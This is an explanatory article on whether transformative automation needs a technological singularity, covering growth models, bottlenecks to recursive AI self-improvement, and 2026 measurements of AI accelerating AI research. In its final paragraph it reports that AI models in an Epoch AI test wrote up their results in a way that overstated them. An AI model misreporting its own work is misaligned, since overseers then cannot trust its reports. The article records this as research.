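# Whether transformative automation requires a technological singularity, and futures in which automation levels off

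## What a singularity, transformative automation and a plateau are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology advances so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often combine it with a second idea, that machines will do so much of the world's work that the economy changes as deeply as it did in the Industrial Revolution. In the usual account, the singularity causes this economic change. AI learns to improve AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and the resulting advances transform the economy.

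Machines might take over most work without runaway progress, or runaway progress might happen inside a few laboratories and leave farms, building sites and hospitals much as they were. Progress could also level off before either happens. Comparing these possibilities requires defining some terms, starting with "singularity", which has at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

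The first comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers mostly date it to 1965) imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Its essential feature is a loop in which AI builds better AI and each round brings larger or faster gains.

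The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium (Vinge 1993). He quoted Good with approval, but for him "the superhumanity is the essence". Once minds greater than ours exist, he argued, our old models of the world stop working, and writers who try to extrapolate meet "an opaque wall across the future". The singularity in this sense is the point beyond which we can't predict. Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030.

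The third meaning comes from mathematics and is older than the other two. A finite-time singularity is growth that, according to a formula, becomes infinite at a definite date. The best-known example is from *Doomsday*, in which Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but they reasoned that a larger human population might grow faster because humans communicate and cooperate. Their best fit was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, which gives about 2.6 billion people with 69 years left. Under this formula, the population doubles each time the number of years left halves, and becomes infinite when none are left.

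The date they chose for infinite population, Friday 13 November 2026, was von Foerster's birthday, and it has now passed without the prediction coming true. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the calculation with data up to 2023. A curve of the same form, reaching infinity in 2030, fit population surprisingly well from 1700 to 2000, but population then fell below it. Extended to 2023, that curve gives close to 40 billion people, while the actual number was 8.06 billion.

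World output has a similar history. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE, and the fitted model goes to infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps that median. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, and points out that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model would predict from earlier history. Such a date is best read as a sign that the formula must fail before then. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, got 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a sign of an abrupt change to some new regime.

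A finite-time singularity, an intelligence explosion and Vinge's horizon need not occur together. Von Foerster's curve reaches a finite-time singularity without any thinking machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the generation time, its term for the time that one trip around the loop takes, to explain why an intelligence explosion need not have a finite date. If an AI always needs at least a month to design and train its successor, a year holds at most twelve rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite at every date, even if the gains per round become enormous. Vinge's horizon does not require Good's loop, because his routes to superhuman minds include biological improvement of the human intellect and very close links between people and computers. If biologists managed the first, we would reach the horizon without any AI having built a better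 AI.

Mixing the meanings of "singularity" causes confusion. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", and an exponential curve never reaches infinity, yet Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, read him as apparently predicting infinite output in finite time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained of the same confusion in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He distinguished Good's and Vinge's ideas from a third, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that technology accelerates along smooth curves which let us predict when future inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky argued that the three ideas support each other in their mild forms but contradict each other in their strong forms. In his example, anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 is denying both that superhuman minds make prediction impossible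 and that they would speed up the trend.

### Growth curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage every year. That percentage can be small, although people often use "exponential" to mean fast. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Over that period, this constant rate multiplies the starting level about twentyfold.

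The curves are easiest to tell apart by their doubling times. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the quantity has a finite-time singularity. If doubling times shrink more slowly than this, their sum may have no limit, in which case growth is faster than exponential but the quantity never becomes infinite in finite time. Aghion and colleagues call this second case a "Type I" growth explosion and the finite-time singularity "Type II". In the table below, A is the quantity that grows, k is a constant and K is a ceiling.

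| Curve | Increase per year | Time to double | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | k | Longer each time | Chess programs, measured in Elo ratings |
| Exponential | kA | Always the same | US output since the 1870s |
| Faster than exponential, no final date | kA log A | Shorter each time, with no limit to the total | An economy with production fully automated and technology still improving, in a model by Aghion and colleagues |
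| Finite-time singularity | kA² | Halves each time | World population from 1700 to 2000 |
| S-shaped (logistic) | kA − kA²/K | Steady at first, then longer, then never | Fruit flies in a milk bottle |

The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, because the term that slows growth starts out tiny. The flies do not look constrained until the bottle is fairly full. Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that the same steady improvement in chess programs is linear in Elo, the standard measure of chess strength, and exponential in the odds of winning, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Claims that AI ability is growing exponentially, or has slowed to a straight line, often depend on a choice of scale that nobody has defended. A finite-time singularity would still appear on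 a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

### Transformative automation and how to measure it

Transformative automation is automation that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists measure it in three main ways.

One measure of automation is the share of tasks that machines do. Aghion and colleagues treat production as a long list of tasks and ask how many still need a person. This share is intuitive but can mislead on its own. In one of their cases, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. At 3 per cent a year, about 95 per cent of those tasks would be automated after a century, yet economic growth in the model holds steady throughout.

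Transformative AI can also be defined by economic growth. According to an earlier version of *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey by the economists Trammell and Korinek, the Industrial Revolution raised global growth from near zero to a little over 2 per cent a year. Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times today's pace. At 25 per cent, the world economy doubles in just over three years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls any growth above 30 per cent a year "explosive". In a stricter sense, explosive growth means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy that grew at 31 per cent for ever would meet Davidson's definition but not the stricter one, because its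 growth would be exponential, at a constant rate.

The last measure is labour's share of income, the part of output paid to people as wages. It has stayed roughly constant through the industrial era. The current version of the survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), defines AI as transformative when it makes capital (machines, buildings, software) a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. Growth then speeds up and labour's share falls towards zero. Wages could still rise if output grew faster than labour's share fell.

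The measures usually move together in these models. Trammell and Korinek describe an exception, with rapid growth and a constant labour share, but set it aside because it depends on one exact form of the equations. Of the three, the growth rate seems closest to what most people mean by a new industrial revolution.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how closely machines can substitute for workers. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when workers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to machines. If every van at a delivery firm needs a driver, a hundred more vans with no more drivers will deliver nothing extra, and the elasticity is zero. If the vans drive themselves, each new one adds as much as the last, drivers are optional, and the elasticity is infinite. Most real cases lie in between.

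The value that matters most is one. Suppose the firm keeps its drivers and buys a hundred times as many vans. In a standard formula,

output = (½V^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where V stands for vans, D for drivers and σ for the elasticity. Start with V and D both at 1, so that vans and drivers each earn half the income.

With an elasticity of two, multiplying the number of vans by a hundred multiplies output by about thirty, and the drivers' share of income drops from 50 to 9 per cent. With an elasticity of one, output rises tenfold and the drivers still get half the income. (The formula is undefined at one, so economists use its limiting form, known as Cobb-Douglas.) With an elasticity of one half, output less than doubles, and no number of vans could double it. The drivers now take 99 per cent of the income, because the firm is short of them.

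Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at no more than one. That is why adding machines has not been enough to sustain growth, and why economies have also needed technology that makes each worker more productive. Technology can change this elasticity, as a driverless van does, and the economic case for transformative AI rests largely on the claim that AI will raise it above one. Likewise, if the elasticity between tasks is below one, they replace one another poorly, and a single essential task that nobody can speed up, called a weak link, limits total output.

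### Three kinds of plateau

"AI has hit a plateau" can also mean several things. One is a capability plateau, a lasting halt, or near-halt, in the improvement of the best AI systems. Vinge described one when he considered what would happen if his singularity never came. Engineers would fail to automate the design of better hardware, performance would level off, and people would have very powerful machines that they could not improve further. He thought this would probably look like a golden age and also like the end of progress.

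An automation plateau is a lasting halt in the growth of the share of tasks that machines do, regardless of what AI could do in principle. For example, if a law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, a better AI model does not change that requirement. Automation could also continue for decades after AI capabilities stopped improving, as firms found uses for existing technology. Vinge's phrase for a future without superhuman minds, "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", describes a world in which firms never finish finding those uses.

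A plateau in economic growth is a separate idea, and it can mean either that output stops rising or only that its growth rate does. The United States has had the second kind of plateau for a century and a half while getting much richer. Better technology does not necessarily end this kind of plateau. Aghion and colleagues note that machine computation has become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while economic growth has not accelerated and may have declined.

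A plateau can follow an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible course in which AI speeds up its own development until the time between generations can get no shorter, then improves exponentially at a very fast rate, and finally levels off. The effect on the economy depends on how high it levels off.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Under these definitions, the question covers two claims, either of which can be true without the other. One is that a singularity is necessary for transformative automation, meaning that the economy cannot be transformed without one. The other is that a singularity is sufficient, meaning that it would always bring the transformation about.

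The answer also depends on the meaning of "singularity". A finite-time singularity is clearly not necessary, since steady growth of 30 per cent a year would transform an economy without its output ever becoming infinite. Vinge's version seems unnecessary too, though less clearly, because machines that did every job about as well as a skilled worker, and more cheaply, could replace most labour without surpassing anyone in every respect. Good's intelligence explosion is harder to rule out as a requirement, because it might be the only practical way to build machines that capable. The table therefore uses Good's meaning.

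| | Economy transformed | Economy not transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI research runs away, and the gains spread to physical production | AI far surpasses humans at thinking, but physical tasks it cannot speed up hold output back |
| No intelligence explosion | Machines take over production, including the making of more machines, while AI improves at an ordinary pace | Capability levels off, or automation does, and growth stays near its old rate |

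If an intelligence explosion is necessary for transformative automation, then the bottom-left box (transformative automation without an explosion) is empty, and if it is sufficient, then the top-right box (an explosion without transformative automation) is empty. Economists have built models that fall in each of these boxes, so neither claim is true as a matter of logic. It is harder to say whether the real economy could end up in either box, given what robots cost, how quickly AI can improve its successors and how many tasks still need a person.

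## When AI that improves AI produces explosive growth, and when it does not

AI that helps to build better AI does not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades without setting one off. The outcome depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. If the rounds keep getting proportionally larger or quicker, growth is explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. If they don't, any speedup may be temporary.

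### The loop, step by step

Suppose an AI company has a fixed stock of chips and an AI system that can do everything its human researchers do. The company runs as many copies of the system as the chips allow and sets them to look for better algorithms. They find one that halves the computing power each copy uses. The same chips can now run twice as many copies, which doubles the company's research staff. The larger staff then looks for the next improvement.

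Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the runaway version of this scenario a software intelligence explosion. It could be especially fast because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to manufacture, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

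Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, the chips of a single leading company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

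A workforce of that size would surely speed up AI research. Whether the research would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly the work gets harder.

### The growth equation

Economists describe the loop with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms (how much research work one chip can supply), dA/dt is how fast A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

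The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for teams duplicating each other's discoveries and for the time big teams spend on coordination. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if λ is 1.

The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already used some of the easy ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of deleting duplicate text from the data used to train AI. If β is 0.5, a company with a fixed human staff would see its percentage growth rate fall by about 29 per cent with each doubling of A.

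With AI researchers, the size of the workforce depends on A. If C is the company's stock of chips, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The number of chips is fixed, so δC^λ is a constant. Calling it k gives

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

When r is exactly 1, A grows in proportion to its own size, so growth is exponential. The growing workforce adds λ to the exponent and the harder problems subtract β, so growth is explosive if λ is greater than β. With the values above, r is 1.1. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which raises the growth rate by 52 per cent. The harder problems cut that higher rate by 29 per cent, for a net rise of about 7 per cent.

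The table shows how long A takes to grow tenfold, and then tenfold again, if k is 1 and A starts at 1.

| r | First tenfold gain | Second | Third | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 time units | 13.7 | 43.2 | Growth continues, ever more slowly in percentage terms |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | A becomes infinite after 5 time units |

With r at 0.5, A still reaches 1,000 after about 61 time units, so a feedback loop too weak to produce explosive growth does not by itself make capability level off. With r at 1.2, each tenfold gain takes about 63 per cent as long as the one before, so A reaches infinity in five time units. The first tenfold gain takes 1.8 units in this case and 2.3 under ordinary exponential growth, a difference small enough that an observer with noisy data could easily mistake one for the other.

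*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the letter r another meaning, the number of times the output of research doubles when the total research ever done doubles. This number is called the "returns to research" and equals λ/β in Jones's equation. It exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does, but otherwise the two differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

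### Explosive growth without a finite-time singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any r above 1 makes A reach infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this is partly an artefact of the formula. If the growth rate is instead proportional to A log A, A grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slowly with that number, in proportion to its logarithm.

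This is a narrow exception as long as improvement is continuous. But real AI development comes in rounds, and if each round takes at least some minimum time, there can be no singularity.

The paper proves that a singularity occurs if and only if infinitely many rounds of improvement would take a finite total time and capability would grow without bound over those rounds. Rounds can shrink towards zero and still fail the first condition. For example, if they take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they shrink too slowly, and their total time grows without limit.

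The size of the gains hardly matters compared with how fast the rounds shorten. A loop whose nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A never reaches a singularity, even though the gains are enormous once A is more than small. A loop whose nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A does reach one, because its rounds shorten just fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

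In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop that would produce explosive growth. Suppose AI does all the work of doubling the speed of computer chips, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and chip speed becomes infinite after four years. The problem is that the AI would also have to build new chip factories at this pace, eventually in an afternoon and later in a second.

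According to the paper, no important part of AI development seems able to speed up like that. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but changes to the scaffold alone would soon stop helping.

An approaching singularity would also be hard to recognize. AI capability could grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next, 30 the month after, and so on for ever without a singularity, though many people would take the first few months as a sign of one. No finite run of measurements can show whether a singularity is coming, because the mathematical condition for one concerns the whole future course of the loop.

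The difference between explosive growth and a one-time speedup may not matter much to the economy. If AI made research ten times faster and it then stayed at that pace, companies would still make a decade's worth of progress every year.

### Loops through the rest of the economy

The equation above keeps the number of chips fixed and leaves out everything outside AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops both restrictions. In its model there are several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software, for example, might help engineers design better chips, which would then run more AI researchers. Besides this technological feedback loop, the model includes an economic one, in which new technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth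 becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a convenient way to calculate whether progress accelerates. The strength of a loop is the product of its links. If 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capable AI speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.6 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.3. The total is the sum of the strengths of separate loops and the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. Progress accelerates only if this total is above one. With β at 0.5, the total is 0.8, so this loop fades out. A second loop with a strength of 0.3 would bring the total to 1.1, although neither loop could cause an explosion alone.

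This helps to explain a striking result from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research and automate just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a finite-time singularity within six years, counted from when AI can do all software research rather than from today. The 5 per cent is more informative than the date, because a little automation elsewhere can matter a great deal when the software loop is already near the threshold.

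As a rough guess, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that AI progress would accelerate at about 50 per cent with the software loop alone, 75 per cent with AI-designed chips as well, and 90 per cent if AI and robots also built the chips. These estimates ignore regulation and other human obstacles. All three loops could also fail or weaken together if, for instance, greater intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

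An intelligence explosion that depends on these wider loops could not happen entirely inside a data centre. AI would already have to be earning money for its owners, helping to design chips and perhaps working in factories. Some of the economic change that people expect to follow the explosion would therefore come before it and help cause it.

### Tasks that only people can do

The discussion so far has assumed that AI can do every research task. According to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, tasks that still require humans need not prevent explosive growth, as long as automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli calculates how fast it must advance in AI research when the number of chips and people is fixed.

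Tadepalli objects that the usual equation treats researchers as interchangeable quantities of labour. It implies that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model separates efficiency (how much work AI does per chip on tasks it can do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

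The tasks in this model are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones left to people limit the output of the whole project. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, if AI can do half the tasks, unlimited chips could raise research output to only about six times what the human staff would produce alone. If AI can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 370 times. The rest of the economy has similar bottlenecks, though many of its tasks are physical.

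An explosion has to meet two conditions. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when AI technology improves by 1 per cent, and μ the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks falls. With σ for the elasticity of substitution, the conditions are

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The condition on the left is λ > β, adjusted for how much efficiency improves. Fast progress in either efficiency or capability can't make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the company can run more AI researchers, but they are eventually held up by the tasks that people still do. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and gains little.

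In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can begin while people still do some of the research, as long as their share of tasks keeps shrinking quickly enough. That share never has to reach zero. Good's machine, by contrast, could surpass every human at everything. Estimates for today's AI companies fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion.

### Experiments need computing power

Researchers also have to test their ideas, which in AI usually means training models on many chips. If research needs experiments and thinking in fairly fixed proportions, adding millions of AIs to do the thinking will achieve little without more chips for experiments.

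Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes this case against an explosion driven by software alone. The research group, which studies trends in AI, had earlier judged such an explosion about as likely as not, assuming that research needs only researchers. It now thinks that assumption is probably wrong. Among the areas of software it compared, AI had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each at three to four times a year. That suggests experiments matter, but it doesn't show whether clever researchers could manage with fewer of them.

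That depends on the elasticity of substitution between experiments and thinking. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. At that value, it calculates, the loop would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient. The formula used earlier for vans and drivers shows why. If experiments and thinking have equal weight and experiments are held fixed, research effort can rise only about fivefold, even as the amount of thinking goes to infinity. Near that limit, the AI company is like one with a fixed human staff, and its growth rate falls as ideas get harder to find.

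Training an AI model is not much like running an American factory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how these companies changed their mix of chips and staff as computing became cheaper relative to salaries.

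Whitfill and Wu got two answers. The companies bought much more computing power per employee as its price fell, which implies an elasticity of 2.58, far above one. If that estimate is right, thinking can replace experiments and an explosion is possible. But the models were also growing, which made experiments at the scale of the best models more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was about zero, which would make more thinking useless without more experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, and if they did, human researchers could have set one off without AI's help.

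The data aren't good enough to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

The effect of a chip shortage depends mostly on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a company can learn from an experiment at a thousandth of full scale, and AI gets better at designing such experiments, the shortage becomes less serious. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but also that small experiments may reveal little about the largest ones. For now, the possible need for large experiments seems the most serious objection to an explosion on a fixed supply of chips. It is a much weaker objection to a broader explosion in which AI also helps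 to make more chips, and even the borrowed figure of 0.7 would still allow a large one-time increase in the speed of research.

### Research divides only so far

The exponent λ allows for some wasted effort, but it sets no limit on how much a company can speed up progress by hiring more researchers. With λ at 0.6, 100,000 times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times faster, and ten billion times as many would make it a million times faster. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it and use the result to decide what to try next.

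Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, concludes that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools raise the limit. An accurate factory simulator, for example, would let many teams test their ideas at the same time. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast such tools improve.

| How fast the limit on useful parallel work rises | What happens once AI does the research |
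|---|---|
| At least as fast as the research workforce | Growth is explosive, as in the usual models |
| Faster than the technology itself, but slower than the workforce | Growth is still explosive, but takes longer |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster than today, but does not keep accelerating |

AI research faces problems like the factory's. Each step in a training run needs the result of the one before, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily shorten any of them. The longest runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can partly get around this by improving a model after its main training or by making training more efficient, though nobody knows how far either method can go. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit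 their discoveries together.

Testing every possible model at once is not feasible. A model with ten trillion adjustable numbers, each either 0 or 1, has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions. Trammell calculates that light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

He also gives reasons to expect AIs to have less trouble than human organizations do. Copies of an AI start with the same knowledge and can exchange code and results without years of education. They can become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and they presumably won't leave to found a rival company. But at present they are too alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

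Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he objects to how people predict it. In the usual models, an explosion follows if algorithms improved faster than the workforce grew, as past data may show. But human research teams rarely came near the limit on parallel work, so their history is weak evidence of how fast that limit can rise. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this limit, so until someone does so on a large scale, any predicted date for an explosion will rest partly on an assumption about it.

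### Skill needs feedback from real use

The objections so far concern how fast AI research can go. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that AI could take over all of this research, but doubts that the resulting AI would be good at much else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself in a closed data centre would score higher and higher on tests without becoming able to run a large company or cure Alzheimer's disease.

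Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise. Developers build practice environments for particular skills, and one supplier describes having an engineer spend a week on each to correct a single failure in a leading model. Most jobs also lack suitable material to practise on. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating, but very few records of every step in a real negotiation. Reed compares this with trying to train a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the major exception, because the code people have put online is the work itself.

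One reply is that future AI may learn from far fewer examples, as people do, but Reed answers that this doesn't help when there are no examples. Another is that AI could practise in simulations. But a simulation needs some way to tell success from failure, and automatic tests are often poor at this even in programming. According to Reed, maintainers of real software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. He also argues that some of the information doesn't exist yet, since nobody can find out what customers will pay for a new product until they can buy it.

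A better reply is that AI does not need to know every job in advance. A capable person can start a new job and learn it within months, and an AI that learned much faster than people could start unprepared and catch up quickly. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such an AI without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This part of his case is less convincing, because testing on programming, mathematics and games could produce a learner that needs very little practice elsewhere, even if it is not perfect. Nobody has shown how well learning skills would carry over to other work, and Reed calls parts of his argument a guess.

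His argument also leaves the central loop mostly unaffected, because an AI researcher can change an algorithm, train a model and see whether it improved, all inside the data centre. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy, and they allow that the narrow kind could accelerate while the broad kind advanced at an ordinary pace. That would be an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, but it would not transform the economy, at least for some time.

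If Reed is right, companies would have to put AI to work in hospitals, shops and factories to make it good at the work done there. They could also build such workplaces themselves, or pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he expects this to be slow and expensive too. How fast AI improved would then depend on how fast it spread through the economy, rather than the spread following a breakthrough in the laboratory.

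## How strong the self-improvement loop is in practice

During 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much their systems help build the next ones, and outside researchers ran their own tests. The results leave little doubt that AI already speeds up AI research, but estimates of how much vary. The strength of Good's loop, in which AI builds better AI, depends on how much sooner the next improvement arrives, and many of the figures measure something else, such as the amount of code AI writes.

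### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The clearest sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks there with access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

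Their main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, AI is adding about 0.8 years of progress at the old rate to each calendar year.

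*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, found that the points on the same graph also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new class of model, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos, suggests that the jump may have come from a larger model and may be temporary. METR adds that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

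Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the company by the same factor. If half of a project's time goes to coding and half to waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster.

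Measures of output have the same problem. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that on a test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster, the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. The company's overall progress did not speed up by anything like that much.

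### What AI agents can do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work in the company's research organization. The agents did very little high-level planning, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them.

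OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of the team's headcount. By that estimate, 60 people with agents would do as much as 100 without them, which amounts to a two-thirds increase in effective staff. If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort in Jones's equation, is 0.6, research would go about 36 per cent faster. This is rough, and researchers may misjudge what the agents are worth, but it suggests how a very useful tool could have a modest effect on the overall pace of research.

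The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a controlled test by METR that compared the cost of human and AI research on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent cost about $2,500 in human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while apparent gains by two older models were noise. METR estimated that the AI models were cheaper than people only for budgets below a limit that ranged from zero to $3,300, depending on the model.

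*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) set a harder problem, asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

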